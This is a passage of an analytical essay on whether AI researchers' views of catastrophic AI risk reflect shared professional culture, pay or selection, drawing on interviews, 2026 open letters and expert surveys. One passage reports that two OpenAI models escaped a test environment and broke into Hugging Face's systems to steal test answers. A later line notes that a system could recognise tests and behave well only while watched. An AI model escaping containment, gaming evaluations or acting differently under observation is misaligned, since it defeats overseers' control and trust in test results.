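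One interview study separates researchers at frontier labs from those elsewhere. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, and nine were at universities. The others worked at big technology companies, a startup and nonprofits. The interviews were mainly about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors until the process no longer needs people.

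Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way. Frontier lab staff mostly saw a clear path to this through steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to remove. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. Most of the participants who expressed little concern about the risks were academics.

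The two groups also described different workplaces. All the frontier lab staff reported regular discussions of self-improving AI, and one said that the company's leaders raised the subject themselves. A professor called skepticism "a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticize seem not to know enough. A doctoral student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One lab researcher claimed that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding. If this secondhand claim is true, money does discourage talk of danger at universities, through research grants.

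Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and the 25 who agreed to take part were not a random sample. The team found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and their own contacts. Many participants had therefore already chosen to work on the question, which probably explains why so many thought it urgent. The program that paid for the study trains people in AI safety, and Krueger had already argued in New Scientist that researchers' dismissiveness was cultural. Field alone sorted the answers into themes, so nobody checked his classification. Participants could also doubt an intelligence explosion without doubting that AI could cause a catastrophe.

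Even so, the pattern is the reverse of what the simple theory about pay predicts, for at least three possible reasons. Lab staff may know more. A former lab researcher said that people inside had watched one argument against rapid progress after another turn out to be false, and many participants expected companies to keep their best models private, which would widen the gap in knowledge. Lab staff may also have been believers before they were hired. Participants at the labs said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join. These moves make the labs more alarmed and the universities calmer without changing anyone's mind, which may explain part of academic skepticism. Finally, the labs may have an interest in belief because, as the more skeptical participants pointed out, they answer to investors and not to reviewers.

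The four former lab researchers could help distinguish these explanations, since they have worked inside a lab and are no longer paid by one. But their views on whether the path was clear were mixed, and four people are too few to settle the question. A better test would follow the same people from their doctorates into their jobs. If selection is responsible, future lab staff should already be more worried as students, whereas inside knowledge or the employer's interest should change their answers after they arrive.

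One professor described Chinese AI companies as practical businesses that want to make money from AI and don't think about it taking over the world. He also said that people on the Chinese social network Weibo don't believe in an intelligence explosion. If he is right, whether people who work for AI companies tend to believe these ideas depends on where they are, and local culture would explain their opinions better than salary does.

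### Whether warnings serve the companies

Skeptics have long said that AI companies spread fear for profit. This claim deserves as much scrutiny as the claim that money makes people complacent. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports two versions of the skeptics' claim. Critics say that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations, and that they invite regulation that would benefit only the dominant companies.

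The idea that the warnings are advertising seems plausible, because an AI powerful enough to end the world could presumably also do a great deal of office work. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that managing investors' expectations is the key to doing so. In September 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Investors who believe the warnings might conclude that the product is extremely valuable, but they might instead conclude that governments will soon ban it.

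Governments had already interfered. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two of its newest models for several weeks that summer to comply with US export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials decided it had similar abilities. Officials were responding to what the models could do, not to talk of extinction, but the episode shows that a reputation for dangerous products can cost a company sales.

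The regulation version has better support. A rule that slowed every frontier developer equally would tend to preserve the current leaders' advantage. Companies also have a less selfish reason to want such a rule, since a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Either motive would lead a company to ask for the same law, so observers can't infer the motive from the request.

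If the worry of frontier lab staff comes from their employers' interests, as the charge holds, then it has a common cause, and an outsider should discount it in the same way as the skeptics' doubt. But the charge also weakens the theory that pay makes researchers dismissive, because money cannot push the same employees mainly toward both calm and alarm. Both accusations can be true only if they apply to different people, for example if a frontier lab gains from talk of AI's enormous power while a firm that sells ordinary software gains from reassurance.

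Executives should sound more frightened about AI in public than they do at work if alarm is a sales pitch, and less frightened if it is bad for business.

### The statements of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026, and 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it by September. The signers include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They warn of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Weeks before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were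 taking.

These signatures would be hard to explain if working for a frontier lab reliably made people dismissive of the risk. The people with the most stock to lose signed a text about the loss of human control. But the statement is weak evidence that employees will defy their employers, because engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic who signed it were agreeing with their bosses. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

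The wording also leaves room for many opinions, and The Decoder reports that the signers do not all agree with each other. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said that "they don't want a pause". In the comments that some signers added, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that people must coordinate to slow a deadly race if they are to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, writes more mildly that signing helps to make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. A signature shows that someone thinks loss of control is possible enough to prepare for, but not how probable they think it is.

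Signatures also clustered by employer. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from its release day has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Google and Meta are far larger than Anthropic, so the share of employees who signed must differ even more than the totals, although most Google and Meta employees don't work on AI. Some signers are recruiters, salespeople and program managers rather than researchers.

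Researchers sorting themselves between companies probably explains part of the clustering. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", appears on the list as an Anthropic employee. When people like Leike became worried about their employer, they stayed in the profession and moved to a company where more of their colleagues shared the worry. The 533 signatures from Anthropic are therefore much weaker evidence than 533 independent judgments would be.

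On September 8 one of the signers, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward AI that improves itself. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also said he was leaving the industry.

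Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he heard the same people express fear privately. If that is accurate, they are holding back their fears in public, not exaggerating them as advertising. Two senior colleagues supported him while still employed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger replied with his own estimate of more than 10 percent and added that the company was "not clearly on track" to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Senior employees usually own the most stock, so if Marks is right, concern tends to increase with financial stake.

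Coxon's finances make the marketing explanation harder to apply to him. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic stock vested, and so had nothing to gain by inflating the company's value, though he still held stock in OpenAI, his previous employer. He had also been at Anthropic for only four months, and said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) adds that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation. The timing shows that he planned the publicity, as people who resign in protest often do, but it has no bearing on whether his colleagues are afraid.

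The private fears he describes remain hearsay. He named nobody, and people tend to confide in those they expect to agree. A worried researcher may hear a lot of worry because calm colleagues don't bring the subject up with him. Some people at a company whose leaders talk openly about catastrophe may also voice fear to fit in, just as academics may hide it.

The replies to Coxon also raise a question about independence. In a "preference cascade", the term paddo borrows for them, people who have been hiding an opinion reveal it once they see others do so. In an information cascade, people adopt an opinion because others hold it. Both look from outside like one voice followed by many, but a preference cascade is much better evidence because the people in it had already made their own judgments. The July statement suggests that at least some of the concern predated Coxon's resignation, since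 Hubinger had signed it too.

### What pay may influence instead

Even if pay doesn't make frontier lab staff dismiss the danger, it may affect what they think should be done about it. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but feel they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, also reports this belief that Anthropic is the only responsible lab. The belief can be sincere and may even be correct, but someone who feared the technology and liked his job would also want to believe it. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead.

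Days later, paddo reports, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Yet Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei had just written that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. The two men have similar fears, but Amodei, who still runs a company, favors the remedy that lets it continue. This is only one comparison, and Amodei may be right that a halt would give the lead to someone worse. But it suggests that money may influence researchers' views on policy and their own employers, where there are financial interests to protect, more than their estimates of the risk.

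In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports that security experts with no stake in either company looked at the same incidents and called for tighter oversight, not panic. They are less alarmed than Hubinger and more concerned than LeCun, and neither stock in a frontier lab nor a machine learning doctorate obviously explains their view.

### The people who did not speak

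The number of signatures does not measure how many employees are worried. Suppose that only worried employees signed. If half of them did, 1,386 signatures would mean 2,772 worried employees, and if one in ten did, 13,860. Employees who did not sign may disagree with the statement, dislike petitions, distrust the US government, or never have opened the email, so it would be wrong to count them all as skeptics or all as worried.

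On the first day's list, 267 people, or nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. They did so even though their companies' most senior scientists had signed, which suggests that some employees expected speaking up to hurt them. Others may only have wanted to avoid reporters and strangers online. At companies whose leaders are hostile to such warnings, employees would risk more by signing and fewer would do it, so a short list from a company can mean that its employees aren't worried or that they are reluctant to say so.

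Some researchers have spoken openly about AI risk only after leaving their jobs. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, according to Fortune (2026). A count of Google's publicly worried scientists a month earlier would have missed one of the most famous people in the field. Fortune (2026), in a second article on the resignation, mentions several earlier departures from OpenAI and Anthropic over safety. But resignations don't reveal hidden skepticism, because an employee who privately thinks the danger is nonsense has no reason to resign over it, and leaving because colleagues worry too much doesn't make headlines. In a company whose head warns of catastrophe, that employee may also have good reason to keep quiet.

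Universities have no equivalent list. Most of the people surveyed work at universities, and if academics stay silent for fear of being taken for crackpots, the profession would sound more skeptical than it is. The AI Impacts median is consistent with this explanation, but it is equally consistent with respondents choosing a number on the spot. A confidential poll could distinguish between these explanations by asking researchers for their own estimate, what they have told colleagues about it, and what they think their colleagues believe. To cover the labs, the poll would have to sample at random from complete staff lists, which only the companies can supply.

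## Whether the profession's skepticism behaves like one opinion

Until somebody runs such a poll, the best place to look for a common cause is in the answers researchers have already given. If one habit of mind produced most of the profession's skepticism, it should have left four marks on those answers:

1. Skeptics should give much the same reasons, because whatever taught them to doubt would also have taught them why.
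2. Their estimates of the risk should lie close together.
3. Machine learning researchers should differ from other professions more than they differ among themselves by country, subfield or career stage.
4. When opinion changes, it should change across the whole profession at about the same time.

These predictions can more easily refute the idea of a single cause than confirm it, since chemists' belief in atoms would pass all four tests too. But if researchers gave unrelated reasons and very different estimates, it would be hard to describe them as holding one opinion.

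### The reasons researchers give

In 2016, AI Impacts first asked researchers how far people's concerns rest on misunderstandings of AI research, and which misunderstandings matter most. Of the 118 people who answered the first question, 74 also described misunderstandings in their own words. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) sorts their answers into 15 categories. Some answers fit more than one category, so there are 102 entries. The table below merges categories that seem to express the same thought.

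| Underlying thought | What respondents said other people get wrong | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| AI is further from general ability than it looks | Underestimating the distance to general abilities (9) or to human-level AI at the current rate (13), otherwise overrating current systems (10) | 32 |
| Machines will not have a will of their own | Expecting AI to control or fight people (11), to be humanlike or sentient (6), to go outside its programming (5), confusing intelligence with something else (4) | 26 |
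| The media mislead people | Taking ideas from fiction (7) or poor reporting (5) | 12 |
| Change will be less drastic | Expecting AI to make people obsolete (7), expecting sudden or surprising events (5) | 12 |
| People worry too little | Underestimating social risks (2), overestimating the distance to strong AI (2) | 4 |
| Everything else | Other ignorance of AI (4), other (12) | 16 |

Grace (2017), who read and sorted the answers, thought the three categories in the top row were basically one view. In her paraphrase, the few impressive results that outsiders see are a large part of everything AI can do, each problem needs a very exact specification, and nobody knows how to build a general system. At most 32 of the 74 people (43 percent) expressed this view, or fewer if some answers fell into two of the categories.

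This skepticism could easily come from one habit of mind. Anyone who built AI systems in 2016 had seen how narrow they were, and had learned the same lesson from benchmark scores and stories of the AI winter. That description was accurate in 2016, but because the skeptics relied on the same observation, it has gone out of date for all of them at once. A researcher who doubted the danger then because AI could do so little needs another reason now that AI systems have earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

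Grace also suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the people they were correcting. In her experience, AI researchers often assume that nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen. So when they meet someone who is worried about AI, they think that person expects dangerous AI soon, and they explain that it is far away. If she is right, many of the 32 entries are replies to a claim that worried people were not making.

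The remaining rows are harder to trace to the same source. Someone could expect general AI within ten years and still think it will have no will of its own, and someone with any view of the risk could complain about films.

Better evidence on reasons comes from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, who interviewed 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Gates asked the researchers what they thought of two arguments, rather than what other people get wrong. One argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is also dangerous.

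Each argument was accepted by 55 people at some point in the conversation. But 58 people rejected the argument about designers' intentions at some point, and only 95 answered it, so at least 18 people both accepted and rejected it. For the argument about shutdown, the same calculation gives at least 15. A researcher who takes both sides in one conversation is probably working the question out as he talks rather than repeating what his profession taught him. Thirty of the people who accepted the argument about designers' intentions had never heard of AI alignment.

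With duplicates merged, the researchers' most common objections come to eight:

- Developers will solve the problem in the normal course of their work.
- Tests will catch it before release.
- Designers will not write objectives that cause it.
- People, or other AI systems, will oversee the system.
- Humans don't share each other's goals perfectly either, which limits how much worse machines could be.
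- Perfect alignment isn't necessary.
- Misuse by people is a bigger concern.
- Other large-scale risks are more dangerous.

The top four objections amount to one idea, that ordinary engineering will take care of the danger. People who spend their careers finding and fixing faults would naturally think so, and the idea closely resembles the cluster of beliefs Field named "AI as controllable tool". The objections about human goals and perfect alignment don't depend on trusting engineers. The last two are mainly about priorities, and a person could raise either while thinking a catastrophe fairly likely.

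Across the survey and the interviews, researchers offered roughly four views about the danger: general AI is far off, machines won't have wills of their own, engineers will handle the problem, and small failures of alignment are tolerable. The researchers therefore don't all share one opinion, but they hold far fewer distinct opinions than there are researchers.

People's stated reasons don't always cause their beliefs. A researcher who finds the whole subject silly may pick whichever objection fits the question, so eight objections could come from a single attitude. The interviews allow a rough check. Of the researchers who answered, 58 percent accepted one of Gates's arguments and 60 percent accepted the other. If a single attitude decided both judgments, close to 60 percent would accept both arguments and the rest would accept neither. If the judgments were unrelated, about 35 percent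 would accept both. Among the 68 academics who judged both arguments, 44 percent accepted both. The judgments are somewhat related, as they should be when two arguments share a premise about highly intelligent systems, but a single attitude doesn't explain them.

The interview figures are approximate. One person sorted most of the answers, without a systematic check. Gates also reported a very low response rate, which favored friendly people, who may be more willing to accept an interviewer's argument.

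### How far apart the estimates lie

The prediction that estimates would vary little is badly wrong. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the answers of the 1,321 researchers who estimated the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, and the standard deviation was 23 percentage points.

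Kauk also shows what a group with a heavily shared source looks like. He put the same question to 241 large language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10 percent, the middle 90 percent of answers ran only from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, and the standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of the researchers'. Answers from models released from March 2026 on were even closer together than those from older models. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgments and probably echo the models' training data, which include published polls of experts. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. If the models are echoing their training data, counting them as 241 more worried opinions would add little evidence, as with the disciples who repeat their guru's view in Goldman's example.

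The researchers' estimates vary widely, unlike the models', but that doesn't prove the researchers judge independently. Suppose a professional culture divided everyone's estimate by ten, so that 50 percent became 5 and 1 percent became 0.1. All the estimates would be wrong in the same direction, but the ratios between them would stay the same. The spread reflects differences in people's individual errors, not the error they share. Some of it may also come from people who picked a number on the spot, which adds variety without adding judgment.

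The spread does rule out a culture that gives its members a fixed answer, as in the earlier model. But researchers may still believe they mostly agree. Grace and colleagues report that when researchers were asked in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task, 44 percent said "not much" and only 10 percent said "a lot", although their forecasts varied enormously. In 2016 more than half had said "not much". A newcomer who defers to the profession's view, as Krueger once did, may be deferring to a consensus that exists mainly in researchers' impressions of each other.

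### Differences within the profession and between professions

In most breakdowns of the AI Impacts survey, groups within the profession differed little. Researchers in universities and in industry both gave a median 5 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The median was 10 percent among researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 5 percent among those with degrees from Europe and North America. On the broader question about AI's long-run effects, all of these groups gave the worst outcome a median probability of 5 percent.

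Skepticism rose modestly with seniority. Among all respondents, 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. The share was 54 percent among people with at least five years in their current field, 51 percent with at least ten, and 48 percent with at least 20. Memories of failed predictions would produce this decline, but so would a general tendency for older people to be calmer. Grace and colleagues consider the effect of seniority small, and probably few respondents had 20 years of experience, since the median respondent had worked in the same area for five.

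The largest reported difference is between people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and people who had thought little about them. In the first group, 71 percent gave the worst outcome more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent in the second. These figures look like a mistake. They imply that about 1,000 people in the two groups gave it more than 10 percent, but only about 1,030 people in the whole sample gave it 10 percent or more. Almost none of the nearly 1,000 other respondents could then have given it more than 10 percent. The medians are more believable. They were 9 percent and 5 percent on the extinction question, and the same for both groups on the long-run question.

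Subfields seem to differ more. In Gates's interviews, the share of people who never accepted each argument varied widely with their kind of research. The table leaves out people who gave no answer and lists people with several specialties in more than one row.

| Subfield | People | Never accepted that AI will miss its designers' intentions, dangerously | Never accepted that AI will resist shutdown, dangerously |
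|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 11 | 58% | 45% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 57% | 47% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56% | 44% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 30% | 42% |
| Statistical inference | 9 | 12% | 22% |

Reinforcement learning researchers train systems by reward and regularly see a program earn its reward in a way nobody wanted, which may be why they found the argument about designers' intentions easier to accept than vision researchers did. Vision researchers were also the least likely to have heard of AI safety. If these explanations are right, the relevant cultures are smaller than the profession, and it matters which subfields a group of skeptics comes from.

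The groups are tiny, though, and the results depend on how researchers are classified. The table classifies them by their websites and publication profiles. When they are classified by how they described their own work, the deep learning group has 10 people instead of 25, and 55 percent of them never accepted the argument about designers' intentions. The result for language researchers has some outside support, since most of the computational linguists surveyed in 2022 also doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe this century. Both results predate ChatGPT.

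Researchers' views may also vary by location. Field and colleagues' study of 25 researchers also appeared as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which adds that several European participants, particularly from Germany and the United Kingdom, were skeptical of an intelligence explosion. One doctoral student contrasted this with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". The study describes its international comparisons as speculative because the sample was small. Together with the contrast between academics and frontier lab staff, they suggest that the prevailing opinion differs between groups within the profession.

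If machine learning's culture pushed estimates down, AI experts should give lower figures than people trained elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, the medians were:

| Group | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% |
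| AI experts | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% |

The AI experts' estimate was eight times the superforecasters' and slightly higher than that of the specialists in other dangers. Only the people who study existential risk were more worried. These differences between groups are larger than most differences within the profession, as the prediction requires, but it also requires AI experts to be less worried than forecasters, and they were more worried. The AI experts had agreed to join a tournament on threats to humanity, so they were probably more concerned than their colleagues, and the uncertainty around their median runs from about 0.5 to 10 percent. The tournament at least doesn't support the idea that training in AI teaches people to overlook a danger that outsiders see.

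### Whether opinions move together

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' combined forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. In the following 14 months it moved by 13 years, to 2047. Researchers revised their forecasts in response to ChatGPT, which came out during those months, or similar events. Forecasts would move this way if researchers took their views from a shared source, but also if thousands of them reacted independently to the same news.

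The movement was also uneven, which is more informative. Of 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, respondents brought 21 forward and pushed 11 back. Over the same 14 months, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent. If skepticism were a single, general distrust of claims about AI, news that weakened it should have both shortened the forecasts and raised the estimates of danger. Researchers evidently treat how soon AI will reach these milestones and how dangerous it will be as separate questions. A few of the best-known people in the field, including Hinton and Bengio, became much more worried in 2023 while the median did not change.

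Opinion about what to do changed on yet another schedule. The share of respondents who thought society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022, before ChatGPT, and then only to 70 percent in 2023. The 2023 respondents came from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two held very similar views to the rest. The published series ends in 2023, so it doesn't cover any effect of the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

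Individual researchers can also change their minds without the rest of the profession. About five months after the interviews, 82 of Gates's participants answered a follow-up question, and 42 said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Those who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions were less likely to say this (45 percent) than those who had not. Twelve of the 82 reported doing something new in their work as a result. Some participants may have said the interview mattered only to be polite. Even so, beliefs that one conversation can shift are less settled than the image of a uniformly dismissive profession implies.

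### Why a survey cannot reveal the error correlation

None of this gives a value for ρ, because ρ describes people's errors, and a survey measures only how much researchers disagree.

The earlier model split each person's error into a shared part and a private part. The private parts show up as the spread of answers, with standard deviation *s*. The shared part moves the group's average away from the right answer by some distance *b*. Since ρ is the shared part's fraction of the total variance, a rough estimate would be:

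ρ ≈ b² / (b² + s²)

In the 2023 survey, the answers had a mean of 16.2 percent, a median of 5 percent and a standard deviation (*s*) of 23 points. Given these figures, the estimate of ρ depends entirely on what probability the evidence justified.

| Probability the evidence justified | Distance *b*, in points | Estimated ρ | Ceiling on independent judgments, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 0 | 0 | None |
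| 5% | 11.2 | 0.19 | 5 |
| Nearly 0% | 16.2 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 50% | 33.8 | 0.68 | 1.5 |

The same survey answers could amount to 1,321 independent opinions or to the equivalent of one and a half. A reader would have to know the actual risk to estimate how far to trust the survey about it. Even then the estimate would be poor, because one profession provides only one example of a shared error, and a group can be close to the right answer by luck.

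A stand-in is possible if there are two groups to compare. Suppose, with invented figures, that two equally large professions have seen the same evidence, and that 60 percent of one and 40 percent of the other dismiss the danger. If the professions differ only in culture, the gap measures what culture does. Overall, half of the people dismiss the danger, and the variance of a yes-or-no answer at that rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each profession's rate lies 0.1 from the overall rate, so the variance between professions is 0.1² = 0.01. The correlation between two members of the same profession is the ratio of the two:

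ρ = 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04

Even with a gap of only 20 points, the members of one profession would then count as at most 1/0.04 = 25 independent judgments under the effective-number formula, however many of them answered.

The stand-in can make ρ too low because it leaves out anything that influences both professions equally. If both had learned to distrust predictions about AI from the same past failures, for example, that would not change the gap between them. Two professions are also a very small sample of the cultures people might have come from, and the usual statistical correction for that would raise ρ to about 0.08 and lower the ceiling to 13.

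It can also make ρ too high, because groups sometimes differ for good reasons. If one profession dismisses the danger less often because its members understand the systems better, treating the gap as shared error would penalize them for being informed. People also choose their professions, so a gap may have existed before their training began. In Gates's interviews, the gap between vision researchers (57 percent) and people in reinforcement learning (30 percent) would give a ρ of about 0.07 and a ceiling of about 14. But with 19 people on each side, chance could produce much of that gap, and people in reinforcement learning may learn more about how objectives go wrong.

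### The same discount for the worried

Skeptics can fairly reply that safety specialists have a culture too. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and the study of threats to humanity, let its organizers publish their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Nine people gave 70 percent or more, and nobody gave less than 5 percent, which was the machine learning researchers' median answer. The summit's question covered all causes, not only AI, so the two groups' answers aren't strictly comparable.

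These leaders share sources at least as plainly as the researchers do. The organizers had invited them to a meeting about existential risk, which few people attend unless they already think the risk is serious. Many had read the same memos, written by attendees for the event. When the poll results came out, one critic objected that the organizers had chosen guests partly for agreement with one set of ideas and had given them memos by its most prominent proponents before polling them. He thought the guests represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking on the subject. An organizer replied that the attendees held a wide range of views, that many had thought about the questions long before, and that many had probably answered before reading the memos. Another reader listed five schools of thought he considered distinct from the one that dominated the summit, and an attendee judged that about half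 of them were decently represented.

The standard deviation of the safety leaders' estimates was 24 points, almost the same as the researchers' 23. The leaders were a hand-picked group who read the same authors, while the survey of researchers covered authors at six publication venues. If the researchers' wide spread proved that their opinions were independent, the leaders' spread would prove the same about theirs.

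Selection can shift a group's answer a long way without any shared training. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard University, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI at a mean of 50.5 percent, with the median between 40 and 60. AI Impacts had obtained a median of 5 percent with a very similar question. The study attributes the gap partly to changes in wording and answer format and to more than two years of progress in AI, and partly to the audience having chosen to come.

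A reader who discounts only one side has built in the conclusion. The table averages the 5 percent median of the 1,321 researchers and the 25 percent median of the 59 leaders, weighting each by its group's effective number of independent judgments. Wherever it applies a discount, it uses a ρ of 0.2. The two groups answered different questions, which the table treats as the same, so the average illustrates the weighting and is not a forecast.

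| Groups discounted | Researchers count as | Leaders count as | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,321 | 59 | 6% |
| Researchers only | 5 | 59 | 23% |
| Leaders only | 1,321 | 5 | 5% |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 15% |

Someone who worries about AI and discounts only the skeptics ends up close to the leaders' answer, because the 59 leaders then have 12 times the combined weight of the 1,321 researchers. Someone who dismisses the worriers as a sect and takes every researcher at face value ends up with the researchers' answer. Each applies the idea of a common cause only to the other side, and so keeps the view they started with.

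Applying the discount to both groups nearly eliminates the researchers' 22-to-1 advantage and puts the result about halfway between the two medians. The weight each group deserves then depends on how accurate its members are and how much error they share. Both groups should face the same test on these points, and they may differ. A small community that reads the same few writers may well have a higher ρ than a profession spread over many countries and subfields. At a ρ of 0.5, for example, the 59 leaders would count as about two independent judgments.

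But the correlation among the leaders' errors is as unknowable as the correlation among the researchers', so the test cannot settle which group to believe. A reader can still judge the reasons each group gives, which are no weaker because a thousand people learned them from the same teacher. Researchers' most common reply to Gates was that tests, oversight and ordinary engineering will catch a dangerous system in time. Safety specialists reply that a capable system could recognize a test and behave well until it was over. Experiments can bear directly on that dispute, and an outsider would learn more from one careful experiment than from the opinions of another thousand researchers or another 59 leaders.
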